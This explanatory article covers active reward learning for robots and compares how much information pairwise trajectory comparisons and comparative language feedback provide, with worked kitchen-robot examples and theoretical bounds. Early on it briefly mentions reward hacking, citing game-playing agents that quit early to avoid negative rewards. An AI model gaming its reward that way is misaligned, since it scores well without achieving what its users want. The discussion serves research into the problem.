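# Active reward learning from natural-language feedback, compared with pairwise trajectory comparisons

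## How a system learns what a person wants from their answers

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a system uses a person's responses to its behaviour to estimate what that person wants. The system shows the person something it did or could do, the person answers, and the system revises its estimate. The answer is usually a choice between two recorded behaviours. Newer methods also accept ordinary sentences, such as "stay farther from the pan", because a sentence can carry more information than a choice. Reward learning is active when the system also picks what to show next, so that it learns as much as possible from the answer.

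### Trajectories, features and rewards

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run of behaviour. For a robot arm, a state might include the position of every joint and a camera image, and an action is the motor command that follows. People care about things like how fast the arm moves rather than these raw numbers, so researchers summarise each trajectory by its features, measurable aspects such as speed or distance to an obstacle. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (2025), Hirota, Yang and colleagues put a robot arm in front of a kitchen set where a spoon hangs on the wall above a pan. They wrote their training sentences around three features: the speed of the gripper, its distance from the pan, and how well it picks up the spoon.

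A reward function scores trajectories by how well they match what the person wants. The simplest useful kind is linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With two features, and with τ (tau) standing for a trajectory,

R(τ) = w₁ × speed(τ) + w₂ × distance(τ)

The sign of a reward weight shows whether a person wants more or less of a feature, and its size shows how much the feature matters to them. Suppose trajectory A scores 8 on speed and 2 on distance from the pan, while trajectory B scores 5 and 6. A person with weights (1, 1) gives A a reward of 10 and B a reward of 11, and so prefers B. A person with weights (2, 1) gives them rewards of 18 and 16, and so prefers A. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that when the reward is a weighted sum like this, learning the reward function means learning the weights.

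Modeling the reward as a weighted sum of features is simple, but it limits which preferences the system can represent. A positive weight on speed means that faster is always better, which is wrong for someone who likes a moderate pace. A feature can be any function of the trajectory, so the usual fix is to choose a better one, such as the difference between the actual speed and a comfortable speed. But no choice of weights can express a preference for something that none of the features measure.

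### Why learn the reward at all

For many tasks, an engineer cannot simply write the weights down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Anyone can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to score success as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A rough substitute is risky because a system that optimises it hard will find ways to score well without achieving the real goal. This is known as reward hacking, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of it, including game-playing agents that quit early to avoid negative rewards.

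Hand-written rewards also take a lot of work, since engineers must design a new one for each task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that try to replace this work with reusable evaluators. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) still calls reward design "a central bottleneck". Even the best engineer would not know what each user prefers, such as how far a household robot should keep from obstacles while it clears plates, or how quickly it should move.

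The older alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward from a person's demonstration of the task. Demonstrating can be difficult, for example when steering an arm with many joints by remote control, and several reward functions can explain the same demonstration. People also do not always want a machine to copy them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. Judging behaviour avoids these problems, because the person only has to recognise what they like.

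A learned reward is an estimate limited by the quality of the person's answers and of the system's interpretation of them, so it is not trustworthy by default. Liang and colleagues describe real-robot results in which learned reward models gave high scores to unsafe or only superficially correct behaviour that human evaluators rejected.

### The loop

In a simple example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a spoon near a hot pan. Its user is one of four people, each with probability 1/4. The first wants the robot to move faster, the second wants it to move slower, the third wants it to stay farther from the pan, and the fourth wants it nearer. Their weights on speed and distance from the pan are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), respectively. Real users care about several features at once and their weights can take any value, but with four people the arithmetic can be done by hand.

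The robot starts from these probabilities, its prior. It then shows the user a query, meaning whatever the person sees before answering, and records the answer. Next it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(w | Q, a) ∝ P(a | Q, w) × P(w)

After a person gives answer a to query Q, the system updates the probability of each set of weights w. It multiplies the old probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new probabilities form the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next round. Bıyık's version of the loop also assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and the person's weights, which lets the system update on one answer at a time.

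The term P(a | Q, w) is the response model, and most of the difficulty sits there. It has to state, for every possible person, how likely each possible answer is. For a pairwise comparison, where the answer says which of two trajectories the person prefers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | w) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If A and B have equal rewards, it gives a 50% chance that the person picks A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how often the stronger player wins. Many versions multiply the rewards by a number called the rationality coefficient. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and the larger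 it is, the more reliably the person picks the better trajectory.

The model implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, but people occasionally press the wrong button whatever the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Torne and colleagues raise the more basic objection that if one trajectory is faster and the other is safer, "which do you prefer overall?" may have no clear answer. The reply then depends on which aspect the person happened to weigh.

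Back in the kitchen, let the robot show two trajectories that pass equally far from the pan but differ by 2 units of speed, and let the user pick the fast one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the following:

| User wants | Prior | Chance of picking the fast one | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Slower | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Farther from the pan | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
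| Nearer to the pan | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The answer nearly rules out the hypothesis that the user wants a slower robot. It doesn't change the probabilities of the two hypotheses about distance from the pan, because a user who cared only about the pan would have chosen at random. The robot then shows a second pair of trajectories, equal in speed but 2 units apart in distance, and the user picks the one farther from the pan. The posterior becomes 0.44 for "faster", 0.44 for "farther", and 0.06 for each of the others, so the robot still cannot tell whether the user wants it to move faster or to stay farther from the pan.

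Some systems don't keep explicit probabilities like these. When the weights can take any value, researchers usually approximate the posterior with a set of sampled weights. Christiano and colleagues replace the linear reward with neural networks and train them to predict the recorded choices. Both approaches still use the same cycle of query, answer and revision.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

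To say how much an answer taught the robot, one needs a measure of uncertainty. The standard one is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where the sum runs over all the possibilities and p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. Four equally likely users have an entropy of 2 bits, the same as two fair coin tosses, so a perfectly informative conversation with the kitchen robot's user would deliver 2 bits and then stop.

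Information gain, also called mutual information, is the expected drop in entropy about the reward function from asking a query:

Gain(Q) = H(before) − average of H(after), over the possible answers

The average weights each answer by its probability because the robot has to choose a query before it knows the answer. For the fast-or-slow query above, the posterior in the table has an entropy of 1.76 bits. The opposite answer would have produced a mirror-image posterior with the same entropy, so the gain is 0.24 bits, well below the 1-bit maximum for a two-way choice.

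Bıyık, Palan and colleagues use this quantity to pick queries. At each step, the system computes the gain for each candidate query and shows the person the one with the highest gain. The usual baseline picks queries at random. The calculation works for any kind of answer if someone can write down a response model for it, which is easy for a choice between two buttons and much harder for an open-ended sentence.

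### Instructions, corrections and comparative feedback

People used language with robots long before anyone tried to learn rewards from it, mostly to give instructions or corrections. An instruction, such as "pick up the spoon", names the task, while a correction, such as "a bit to the left", changes the motion under way. A system can follow both perfectly without learning anything about the person that it could use later.

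In comparative language feedback, a person says how a trajectory they have been shown should change. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who watches one trajectory and says "move farther from the stove". Although this could pass for a correction, the system uses it as evidence about a lasting reward function, which the robot can apply when the pan has moved or the task has changed.

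Hirota and colleagues tried both uses in simulation. When the robot used each sentence only to adjust its last trajectory, it improved over fifteen rounds but did not reach the best available behaviour. The robot made each adjustment without regard to the earlier ones, so it could cycle among several good trajectories. Estimating a reward avoids this problem because the estimate uses every past sentence.

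Even a plain instruction can reveal a preference. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, consider a traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight". The request selects a flight, but it also suggests that the airline matters more to the traveller than the price, because they could have called it "the expensive flight". The best kind of language depends on how long the system must act alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, simulated a speaker who guides a mushroom forager with either instructions ("take this one") or descriptions of what is valuable ("green ones are good"). The forager earned more from instructions when it had only the current patch to deal with, and more from descriptions when it had to handle many unseen patches. Comparative feedback resembles both, because it refers to a particular trajectory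 and also names a feature that will matter again.

*Pack It My Way* (2026) directly tests whether a learned preference carries over to a new layout. A robot places an object, a person corrects the placement once, and the experimenters then rearrange the two objects around it. The robot can succeed on the new layout if it stored the relationship between the objects, but not if it stored only the corrected coordinates.

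### Where the method came from

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) began the line of work that led to active language feedback. Its system generated pairs of driving trajectories, choosing each pair to eliminate as much of the space of candidate reward weights as possible. The same year, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons on a much larger scale to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, taking 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) instead inferred weights from whatever human teachers typed, such as praise, advice in hindsight or remarks about which objects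 were valuable. Yang and colleagues introduced reward learning from comparative language in 2024, and Hirota and colleagues, an overlapping team, added active querying a year later. In the newest work, Torne and colleagues combine language with comparisons. People name the aspects they care about in their own words, then make a pairwise comparison on each.

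## How much one pairwise comparison can teach

The fast-or-slow question in the kitchen gave the robot 0.24 bits of information. The robot would have learned more from a better question, but a choice between two trajectories provides at most 1 bit on average, and real choices provide less.

### Why the limit is one bit

Bıyık and colleagues rewrite information gain in terms of the answer:

Gain(Q) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w), over the possible weights w

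H(answer) measures the uncertainty in the system's prediction of the person's choice. H(answer | w) measures the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known exactly. With two possible answers, the first is at most 1 bit, the entropy of a fair coin, and the second is at least zero, so their difference cannot exceed 1 bit, however many features there are and whatever form the reward function takes. A comparison reaches this limit only if the system assigns both answers equal probability and knowing the weights would make the answer certain. A surprising answer can reduce the entropy of the system's distribution over the weights by more than 1 bit, but the expected reduction cannot exceed 1 bit.

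Real people make mistakes. Suppose a user picks the better trajectory 90% of the time, and the system starts with no idea which one is better. The system's uncertainty is 1 bit before the answer and H(0.1) = 0.47 bits after it, the entropy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The gain is 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate removes almost half of the information because the system doesn't know which answers are wrong. At 75% accuracy the gain is 0.19 bits, and at 55% it is below 0.01.

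### Indifference and mixed pairs

If the kitchen user has the same 90% accuracy, the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model is about 2.2. The robot shows two trajectories that differ only in speed. For each of the two possible users who care about speed, the answer has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. The two who care only about the pan choose at random, so their answers have an uncertainty of 1 bit each. Subtracting the average, 0.73 bits, from the answer's total uncertainty of 1 bit leaves a gain of 0.27 bits.

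Suppose instead that one trajectory is both faster and farther from the pan than the other. Every possible user has a favourite, and the gain rises to 0.53 bits. If the user picks the fast, distant trajectory, the posterior is 0.45 for "faster", 0.45 for "farther" and 0.05 for each of the others. The choice nearly rules out half of the possible users, but it doesn't show whether speed or distance decided it.

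Another mixed pair can break the tie. The robot shows the user a fast trajectory near the pan and a slow one far from it, and the user picks the fast one. The probability of "faster" rises to 0.81. Together, the two mixed questions provide 1.06 bits of information, while two questions that each vary a single feature provide 0.53.

Mixed pairs do better in the calculation, but people may answer them less accurately. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) reports a pilot in which a few people judged simulated driving. Their estimated rationality coefficient was 1.6 when they only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also named the feature behind each choice. For a reward difference of 1, those values imply accuracies of 83% and over 99%, or 0.35 and 0.97 bits per balanced comparison. The method with the extra question also selected pairs that differed in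 very few features, so the higher coefficient could be due to the simpler pairs, to naming the feature, or to both.

Asking about one feature at a time yields less information per question as the number of features grows. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) analyses a person who cares about one of N features when the system does not know which. A single-feature comparison tests the right one with probability 1/N, and otherwise the person is indifferent. With ten features and 90% accuracy, each question yields only about 0.05 bits.

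### From bits to numbers of comparisons

The minimum number of answers a system needs is the number of bits it needs divided by the bits each answer provides. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) applies this to sorting. Finding the correct order of 100 trajectories takes log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits, so it takes at least 525 comparisons from a person who never errs and at least 989 from one who is right 90% of the time. The paper's best method needs about twice the minimum for long lists. Repeating every comparison a fixed number of times and taking the majority answer isn't good enough for long lists, because some of the majorities will be wrong.

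Searching along a single ordered scale takes far fewer answers. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives a method for which the number of answers needed approaches log₂(n) divided by the bits of information in each answer, as the number of positions n grows. Finding a threshold among 1,024 speed settings takes at least 10 answers if they are always correct, or at least 19 if they are 90% accurate.

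Features also reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank items, because they restrict which orders are possible. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) represent each item as a known point in a d-dimensional space, for instance with one dimension per feature. The person's ideal is another point in that space, and they prefer whichever item is closer to it. The points equally far from any two items form a flat boundary, and the person's choice between those items shows which side of it their ideal is on.

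With n items there are about n²/2 such boundaries, which cut the space into regions. All ideals within one region produce the same ranking, so counting rankings means counting regions. In d dimensions, m boundaries create on the order of mᵈ regions, so the number of rankings grows like n²ᵈ. Since each answer supplies at most 1 bit, any method needs at least

log₂(number of rankings) ≈ 2d × log₂(n)

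comparisons for large n. For 100 items in two dimensions, their counting formula gives about 12 million rankings. A system could in principle identify the right one with 24 comparisons, compared with 525 when any order is possible.

This bound assumes that the system knows where every item lies, that distance to the ideal determines the ranking, and that the person's answers never contradict that ranking. It is also only a minimum, and even in two dimensions some arrangements of items require at least n − 1 comparisons. On average, though, an algorithm that skips every question whose answer follows from earlier answers needs only a constant multiple of d log n comparisons. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, it never used more than twice the minimum. Choosing pairs at random requires comparing almost all of them to determine the full ranking.

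A robot needs the reward weights more than it needs a ranking of one particular set of trajectories. For a rough count, suppose that each weight lies between −1 and 1 and the robot wants to place it in one of 16 equal intervals. That takes 4 bits per weight, or 12 bits for the three features that Hirota and colleagues used. In general,

comparisons needed ≥ d × log₂(intervals per weight) / (bits per answer)

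This overcounts slightly if the robot only needs to know which trajectory is best, because doubling every weight doesn't change the order of the trajectories.

| What the system must find out | Bits | Minimum with perfect answers | Minimum at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four kitchen users it has | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 weights, 16 intervals each | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| Order of 100 items in two dimensions | 23.5 | 24 | 45 |
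| 10 weights, 16 intervals each | 40 | 40 | 76 |
| Order of 100 items, no structure | 525 | 525 | 989 |

These minimums assume that the system adapts its questions to earlier answers. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) shows that locating a person's ideal point with a list of comparisons fixed in advance takes at least 2nR/(eε) comparisons, where n is the number of dimensions, R is the radius of the region to search, ε is the allowed error and e is about 2.72. In three dimensions with R/ε = 8, that is 18 comparisons, not far above the 12-bit minimum. With 16 times the precision, the fixed list grows to 283 comparisons, while the information required only doubles to 24 bits. The paper's adaptive scheme needs on the order of n log n × log₂(R/ε) comparisons, so each doubling of precision adds a constant number of questions.

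### When people do not look closely

The counts so far treat accuracy as fixed. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, lets it depend on how much of the relevant difference a person notices. In this model,

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. Δ is the reward difference the person would perceive after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is zero or more and can change between queries, and η captures default leanings, such as a habit of picking the first option. With β = 1 and η = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

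An even split of answers now has two explanations. The trajectories may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that people miss. For example, a gripper may pass dangerously close to the pan in a video shot from directly above, where its height is hard to see. If β is zero and there is no default leaning, the answer is a fair coin toss, which has the maximum entropy of 1 bit but carries no information about the reward. A system that scores questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would give this one the highest possible score.

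When attention is low, the information per answer is proportional to β², so halving attention quadruples the number of answers required. Suppose that the system must decide whether A is better than B by δ or worse by δ, with an error probability of at most α. If there is no default leaning and the system knows β, then Xing proves that the number of answers n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

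For δ = 2 and an error probability of 5%, a slightly tighter version of the bound gives a minimum of 2 answers at β = 1 and 82 at β = 0.1.

A more general theorem covers any finite set of candidate reward functions, even when the system chooses each query based on earlier answers. The error probability stays high until how well each answer could distinguish the candidates, summed over all answers, is large enough. Xing concludes that total attended information limits recovery, rather than the number of labels (recorded answers). A few careful judgments can therefore reveal more about the reward function than many careless ones.

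Xing adds that better query selection cannot substitute for attention if it leaves attention unchanged. This claim is narrow because the bound depends on the product βδ, so a robot can still offset low attention by showing trajectories that differ more. That doesn't work if the difference isn't visible in the video at all, in which case the remedy is a better camera angle or more time to look.

The model also undermines the common practice of inferring how strongly someone prefers an option from how often they choose it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that Bradley–Terry-style errors reveal the size of the differences between trajectories, while perfectly consistent choices reveal only their order. With β = 1, a person who picks A 73% of the time has a difference of 1. But if attention can vary, the same 73% could come from a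 difference of 10 with β = 0.1, and repeating the question would not distinguish the two.

The theorems hold if people answer as the model assumes, but the evidence that they do is limited. Xing motivates the model with an economic theory of costly attention but does not derive it from that theory in general. The best data come from an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each answer carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed difference between the bars and almost none about the size of that difference. People's sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. These judgments were about angles and had correct answers, so they don't establish how people attend to robot trajectories.

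A second test used 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the replies of two language models. The votes contained more cyclic patterns than chance would explain, so no single score per model could reproduce them. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could pooling people with different tastes. The misfit was also tiny, about 0.001 bits per vote after correcting for sampling noise.

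### How far good questions help

Much of the loss is avoidable. A robot that halves a range of speeds from 0 to 10 m/s might ask about 4.9 versus 5.1, an example from Bıyık and colleagues, and few people could tell those apart. Selecting for information gain avoids such questions because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) shows that, for linear rewards, this uncertainty is smallest when the trajectories' features are as far apart as possible. If the mixed kitchen pair differs by 4 units on each feature instead of 2.2, its information gain rises from 0.53 to 0.87 bits. But if people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, no pair can provide more than 0.71 bits.

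Another option is to let people say they have no preference. If every kitchen user answered perfectly and pressed "about equal" when indifferent, the speed-only question would yield 1.5 bits instead of 0.5. The one-bit limit no longer applies because there are three possible answers. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, the extra option consistently reduced wrong answers. Participants in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) found this format slightly but consistently easier than a slider showing how strongly they preferred one trajectory.

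The main argument for comparisons is that they are easy to answer. Bıyık acknowledges that they contain much less information than demonstrations, which supply an action at every step. Still, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds cases where a comparison teaches more. A noisy demonstrator with many options will often choose a mediocre, uninformative one, while a comparison can limit the choice to two informative extremes. Each comparison also yields at most one bit, but people may answer comparisons fast enough to give more information per minute than they would by writing sentences.

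### When more comparisons are not enough

Comparisons are the main limit on learning when the features and response model are sound but the person will answer only a few questions. Twenty answers at 90% accuracy provide at most about 11 bits, and the ten weights in the table require 40, so richer answers would help.

Pairwise comparisons help much less if the features are wrong. Jamieson and Nowak tested their method on human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were. Even the best two-dimensional map of the signals contradicted 23% of the judgments. More comparisons could not have fixed that, and adding a third dimension only reduced the figure to 21%.

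Even with unlimited answers, an inaccurate response model can lead to the wrong ranking. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies systems that serve many people with different preferences. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A by 2 units of reward and 40% prefer B by 4. B has the higher average reward, but under the Bradley–Terry model A wins 54% of the votes. Collecting one vote from each of a million more people would only confirm the 54%. To learn how strong each preference is, the system must ask the same person about the same pair several times. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats must grow with log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average reward that the system has to detect. A household robot with a single user avoids this problem unless it uses answers from other homes or its user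 wants different things in different tasks.

A developer can look for these problems by holding back some answers and testing how accurately the system predicts them. If accuracy keeps improving as the system learns from more comparisons, the number of answers is still the main limit. If accuracy levels off well below the rate at which the person gives the same answer to a repeated question, the features or the response model are more likely to be the limit. That rate is an imperfect benchmark, because a person can make the same mistake every time.

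## How much one sentence of feedback can teach

A user who watches one trajectory and says "move faster" tells the robot which way to change its speed, and also that they chose to mention speed when they could have mentioned anything else. In a pairwise comparison, the robot sets the topic instead, by choosing which two trajectories to show.

### A direction and a choice of topic

Yang and colleagues draw two preferences from one sentence of feedback. They treat "move farther from the stove" as a preference for an imagined trajectory, like the one shown but farther from the stove. They also assume that the user prefers this change to the changes other sentences would have produced, and they encode this assumption in a second term of the training loss.

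A numerical score does not show what the feedback is about. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes fantasy and adventure books. One recommender suggests finance books, and another suggests books in the right genres that the reader already knows. Both may get the same low score, although only the finance recommender should change genre.

In the kitchen, each of the four possible users has one thing to say: "faster", "slower", "farther" or "nearer". Suppose the robot interprets the sentence correctly 85% of the time and mistakes it for each of the other three meanings 5% of the time. Before the user speaks, all four interpretations are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the robot already knew what the user wanted, its uncertainty about the interpretation would be

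H = −0.85 × log₂(0.85) − 3 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05) ≈ 0.85 bits

(The match with the 85% accuracy is a coincidence.) The information gain is the difference, about 1.15 bits.

If the robot hears "faster", the probability that the user wants more speed rises from 0.25 to 0.85. Two mixed comparisons at 90% accuracy gave 1.06 bits and raised the leading hypothesis to 0.81, so in this example one sentence gives slightly more information than two comparisons. The advantage depends on how accurately the robot interprets sentences. If it interpreted only two in three correctly, a sentence would give about 0.55 bits, roughly the same as one mixed comparison.

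The 1.15 bits split into information about the feature and information about the direction. The robot identifies the right feature 90% of the time, with the right direction in 85% of cases and the wrong one in 5%. Knowing the feature with 90% accuracy is worth 0.53 bits, the same as one mixed comparison, so nearly half of what the robot learns comes from the user's choice of topic. The direction adds the other 0.62 bits.

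This calculation assumes that users always mention what they care about, whatever the robot has just done. But someone who cares mostly about speed has no reason to mention it if the robot is already fast enough. Yang and colleagues build this into their simulated users, whose chance of mentioning feature i is proportional to

exp(wᵢ × gapᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the user's weight on feature i, and gapᵢ is the feature's value in the user's best trajectory minus its value in the trajectory shown. Suppose a user has a weight of 2 on speed and 1 on distance from the pan, and the trajectory shown falls short by 1 unit of speed and 3 units of distance. The product of weight and gap is 2 for speed and 3 for distance, so this user mentions the pan 73% of the time, even though each unit of speed is worth twice as much to them. A robot that took the topic as a direct sign of importance would rank the weights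 in the wrong order, so it has to account for how much each feature could have improved.

### Meanings rather than wordings

The number of meanings a robot can distinguish limits how much it can learn from one sentence of feedback. If it interprets "speed up", "go quicker" and "you're too slow" as the same request, it learns nothing more from the user's choice of wording.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a short proof of the general rule that choosing one of N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂(N) bits. The limit holds because nothing computed from the choice can contain more information than the choice itself. Selecting one of eight training runs, for instance, conveys at most 3 bits. By the same argument, a system that sorts every sentence into one of M meanings learns at most log₂(M) bits from each sentence.

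Yang and colleagues used a language model to expand their lists of feedback into hundreds of sentences for each of two robot simulators, Meta-World and Robosuite. The 660 Meta-World sentences describe only three features (the arm's height, its speed and its distance from a button), and each feature can only go up or down. That makes six meanings, so one sentence can carry at most 2.6 bits, compared with up to 9.4 if every sentence had its own meaning. Robosuite has fewer sentences, 629, but each can carry more information because they cover five features and so ten meanings.

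| Setting | Sentences | Meanings | Most bits per sentence | Bits at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen example | – | 4 | 2.0 | 1.15 |
| Meta-World | 660 | 6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Robosuite | 629 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

The last column assumes that all meanings are equally likely and that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones. In practice some meanings are rare. For example, one Robosuite feature is how well the robot lifts a cube, and hardly anyone would ask it to lift the cube badly. Excluding that meaning leaves nine instead of ten, and if those nine are equally likely, the ceiling is 3.2 bits.

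Yang and colleagues report test accuracies of 82.9% in Meta-World and 84.9% in Robosuite, but on an easier task than the one the 85% refers to. Their system is given two trajectories and a sentence describing how they differ, and only has to get the direction of the difference right, so guessing would score 50%. The test does not measure how often the system would confuse "faster" with "higher". If the system's errors are random, 84.9% accuracy on a two-way test corresponds to 0.39 bits.

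Extra paraphrases still help the system recognise a request however the user phrases it, but raising the ceiling requires the system to distinguish more meanings. Distinguishing small changes from large ones, such as "a bit faster" from "much faster", doubles the number of meanings and adds at most 1 bit. Accepting requests about several features at once adds more. If the user can ask to increase or decrease each of three features, or leave it out, there are 26 possible requests, or 4.7 bits.

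A sentence can also state a rule that covers many trajectories. In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), users comment freely on the results of experiments, and a language model turns the comments into pairwise preferences between results. A statistical model learns from these preferences and picks the next experiments. The method beat alternatives that asked for structured answers such as comparisons, and its advantage was largest when feedback was scarce.

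Suppose a kitchen robot has recorded ten trajectories and the user says "never come within 10 centimetres of the pan". If four of the ten break the rule, the sentence determines 4 × 6 = 24 pairwise comparisons. Together, these contain at most log₂(11) ≈ 3.5 bits about where the limit lies, because a distance limit can divide ten trajectories in at most eleven ways. A system that treated them as 24 independent answers would become far too confident, especially if it had misrecognised the number.

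### Feedback that points to the mistake

Nobody can write down a full response model for open-ended sentences. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) develop a theory that requires less than this. In their setting, a system repeatedly takes an action and receives a comment in words, but never sees the action's reward. A hypothesis is a description, such as a text about a user's taste in films, that is complete enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action.

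The system tests hypotheses with a verifier, a function that takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns a penalty between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero if the feedback is consistent with the hypothesis, so the verifier can show that a hypothesis is wrong but not that it is right. In one example, a coin has a 0%, 10% or 50% chance of landing heads, the system guesses heads, and the feedback is "match". The verifier penalises the 0% hypothesis, because a coin that never lands heads could not produce a match. It gives the other two no penalty, whereas Bayes' rule would also favour 50% over 10%.

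Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its transfer eluder dimension. Imagine listing actions one after another. An action earns a place on the list if two hypotheses could both fit the feedback on all the earlier actions and still disagree about this action's reward. The dimension is the length of the longest possible list. With a tolerance ε, action a qualifies if some pair of hypotheses η and η′ satisfies both

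total excess penalty of η on the earlier actions ≤ ε²

|reward of a under η − reward of a under η′| > ε

where η′ generates the feedback, and "excess" means above the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis could achieve on it. When the dimension is small, a few comments are enough to predict the rewards of all the other actions. If the kitchen robot understood every sentence perfectly, the dimension would be 1, because one sentence would identify the user.

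The main example is a reasoning problem that works like a combination lock. The solution is a hidden sequence of L steps, with S options for each step, and the reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With S = 10 and L = 5, there are 100,000 possible sequences.

| Feedback on each attempt | Dimension grows like | Bound for S = 10, L = 5 | Bits from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
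| Whether all steps are right | Sᴸ | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 51 | 0.52 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 | 3.7 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 | 16.6 |

If the system learns only whether the whole sequence is right, it has to try sequences one by one. If it also learns where the first mistake is, it can solve the steps in order, trying up to ten options for each. With a correction, it doesn't need to try options, and a full demonstration shows it the whole correct sequence. The last column gives the bit count for the same example, assuming all sequences are equally likely at the start.

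The drop from 100,000 to 51 occurs because the system can almost always predict the right-or-wrong verdict, so the verdict gives it little information. Naming the first wrong step gives more, but still only 0.52 bits on the first attempt, less than the 1-bit maximum of a yes-or-no answer. A yes-or-no question that divided the remaining sequences in half would give 1 bit, and 17 such questions would identify the solution. The exponential advantage that Xu and colleagues prove is therefore over an all-or-nothing reward. It does not carry over to well-chosen pairwise comparisons of robot trajectories, whose rewards usually give partial credit.

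More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that learning from feedback is no harder, by their measure, than learning from the reward itself if the verifier can tell apart any two hypotheses that assign different rewards to the action taken. Comparative sentences may not meet this condition, since a user could say "move faster" about a nearly perfect trajectory or a terrible one. According to Xu and colleagues, pairwise comparisons and demonstrations don't meet it.

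Demonstrations rank highest in the table because the learner only has to identify one hidden sequence. A reward function also has to rank trajectories that nobody would demonstrate. For linear rewards, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that after every possible answer of each type, comparisons leave a smaller set of candidate weights than either demonstrations or corrections. This is because comparisons can pair any two trajectories, while a demonstration implies that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as any other from the same starting state, and a correction compares two trajectories with the same start. The result describes what remains unknown after all the answers, so a demonstration could still teach more per answer early on.

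### What the guarantees depend on

Xu and colleagues turn the theory into an algorithm called HELiX. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback almost as well as the best one does. If a single action is best under all of them, HELiX takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action that has the highest predicted reward under any remaining hypothesis. Either the action earns that reward, or the feedback helps rule out the hypothesis that predicted it.

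The guarantee limits regret, the total reward lost compared with taking the best action every time. Over T rounds, HELiX's regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), multiplied by the square root of the dimension and a term for the number of hypotheses. The bound on average loss per round therefore shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the penalty is a squared prediction error, the regret bound grows as about √T, and halving the bound on average loss takes only four times as many rounds.

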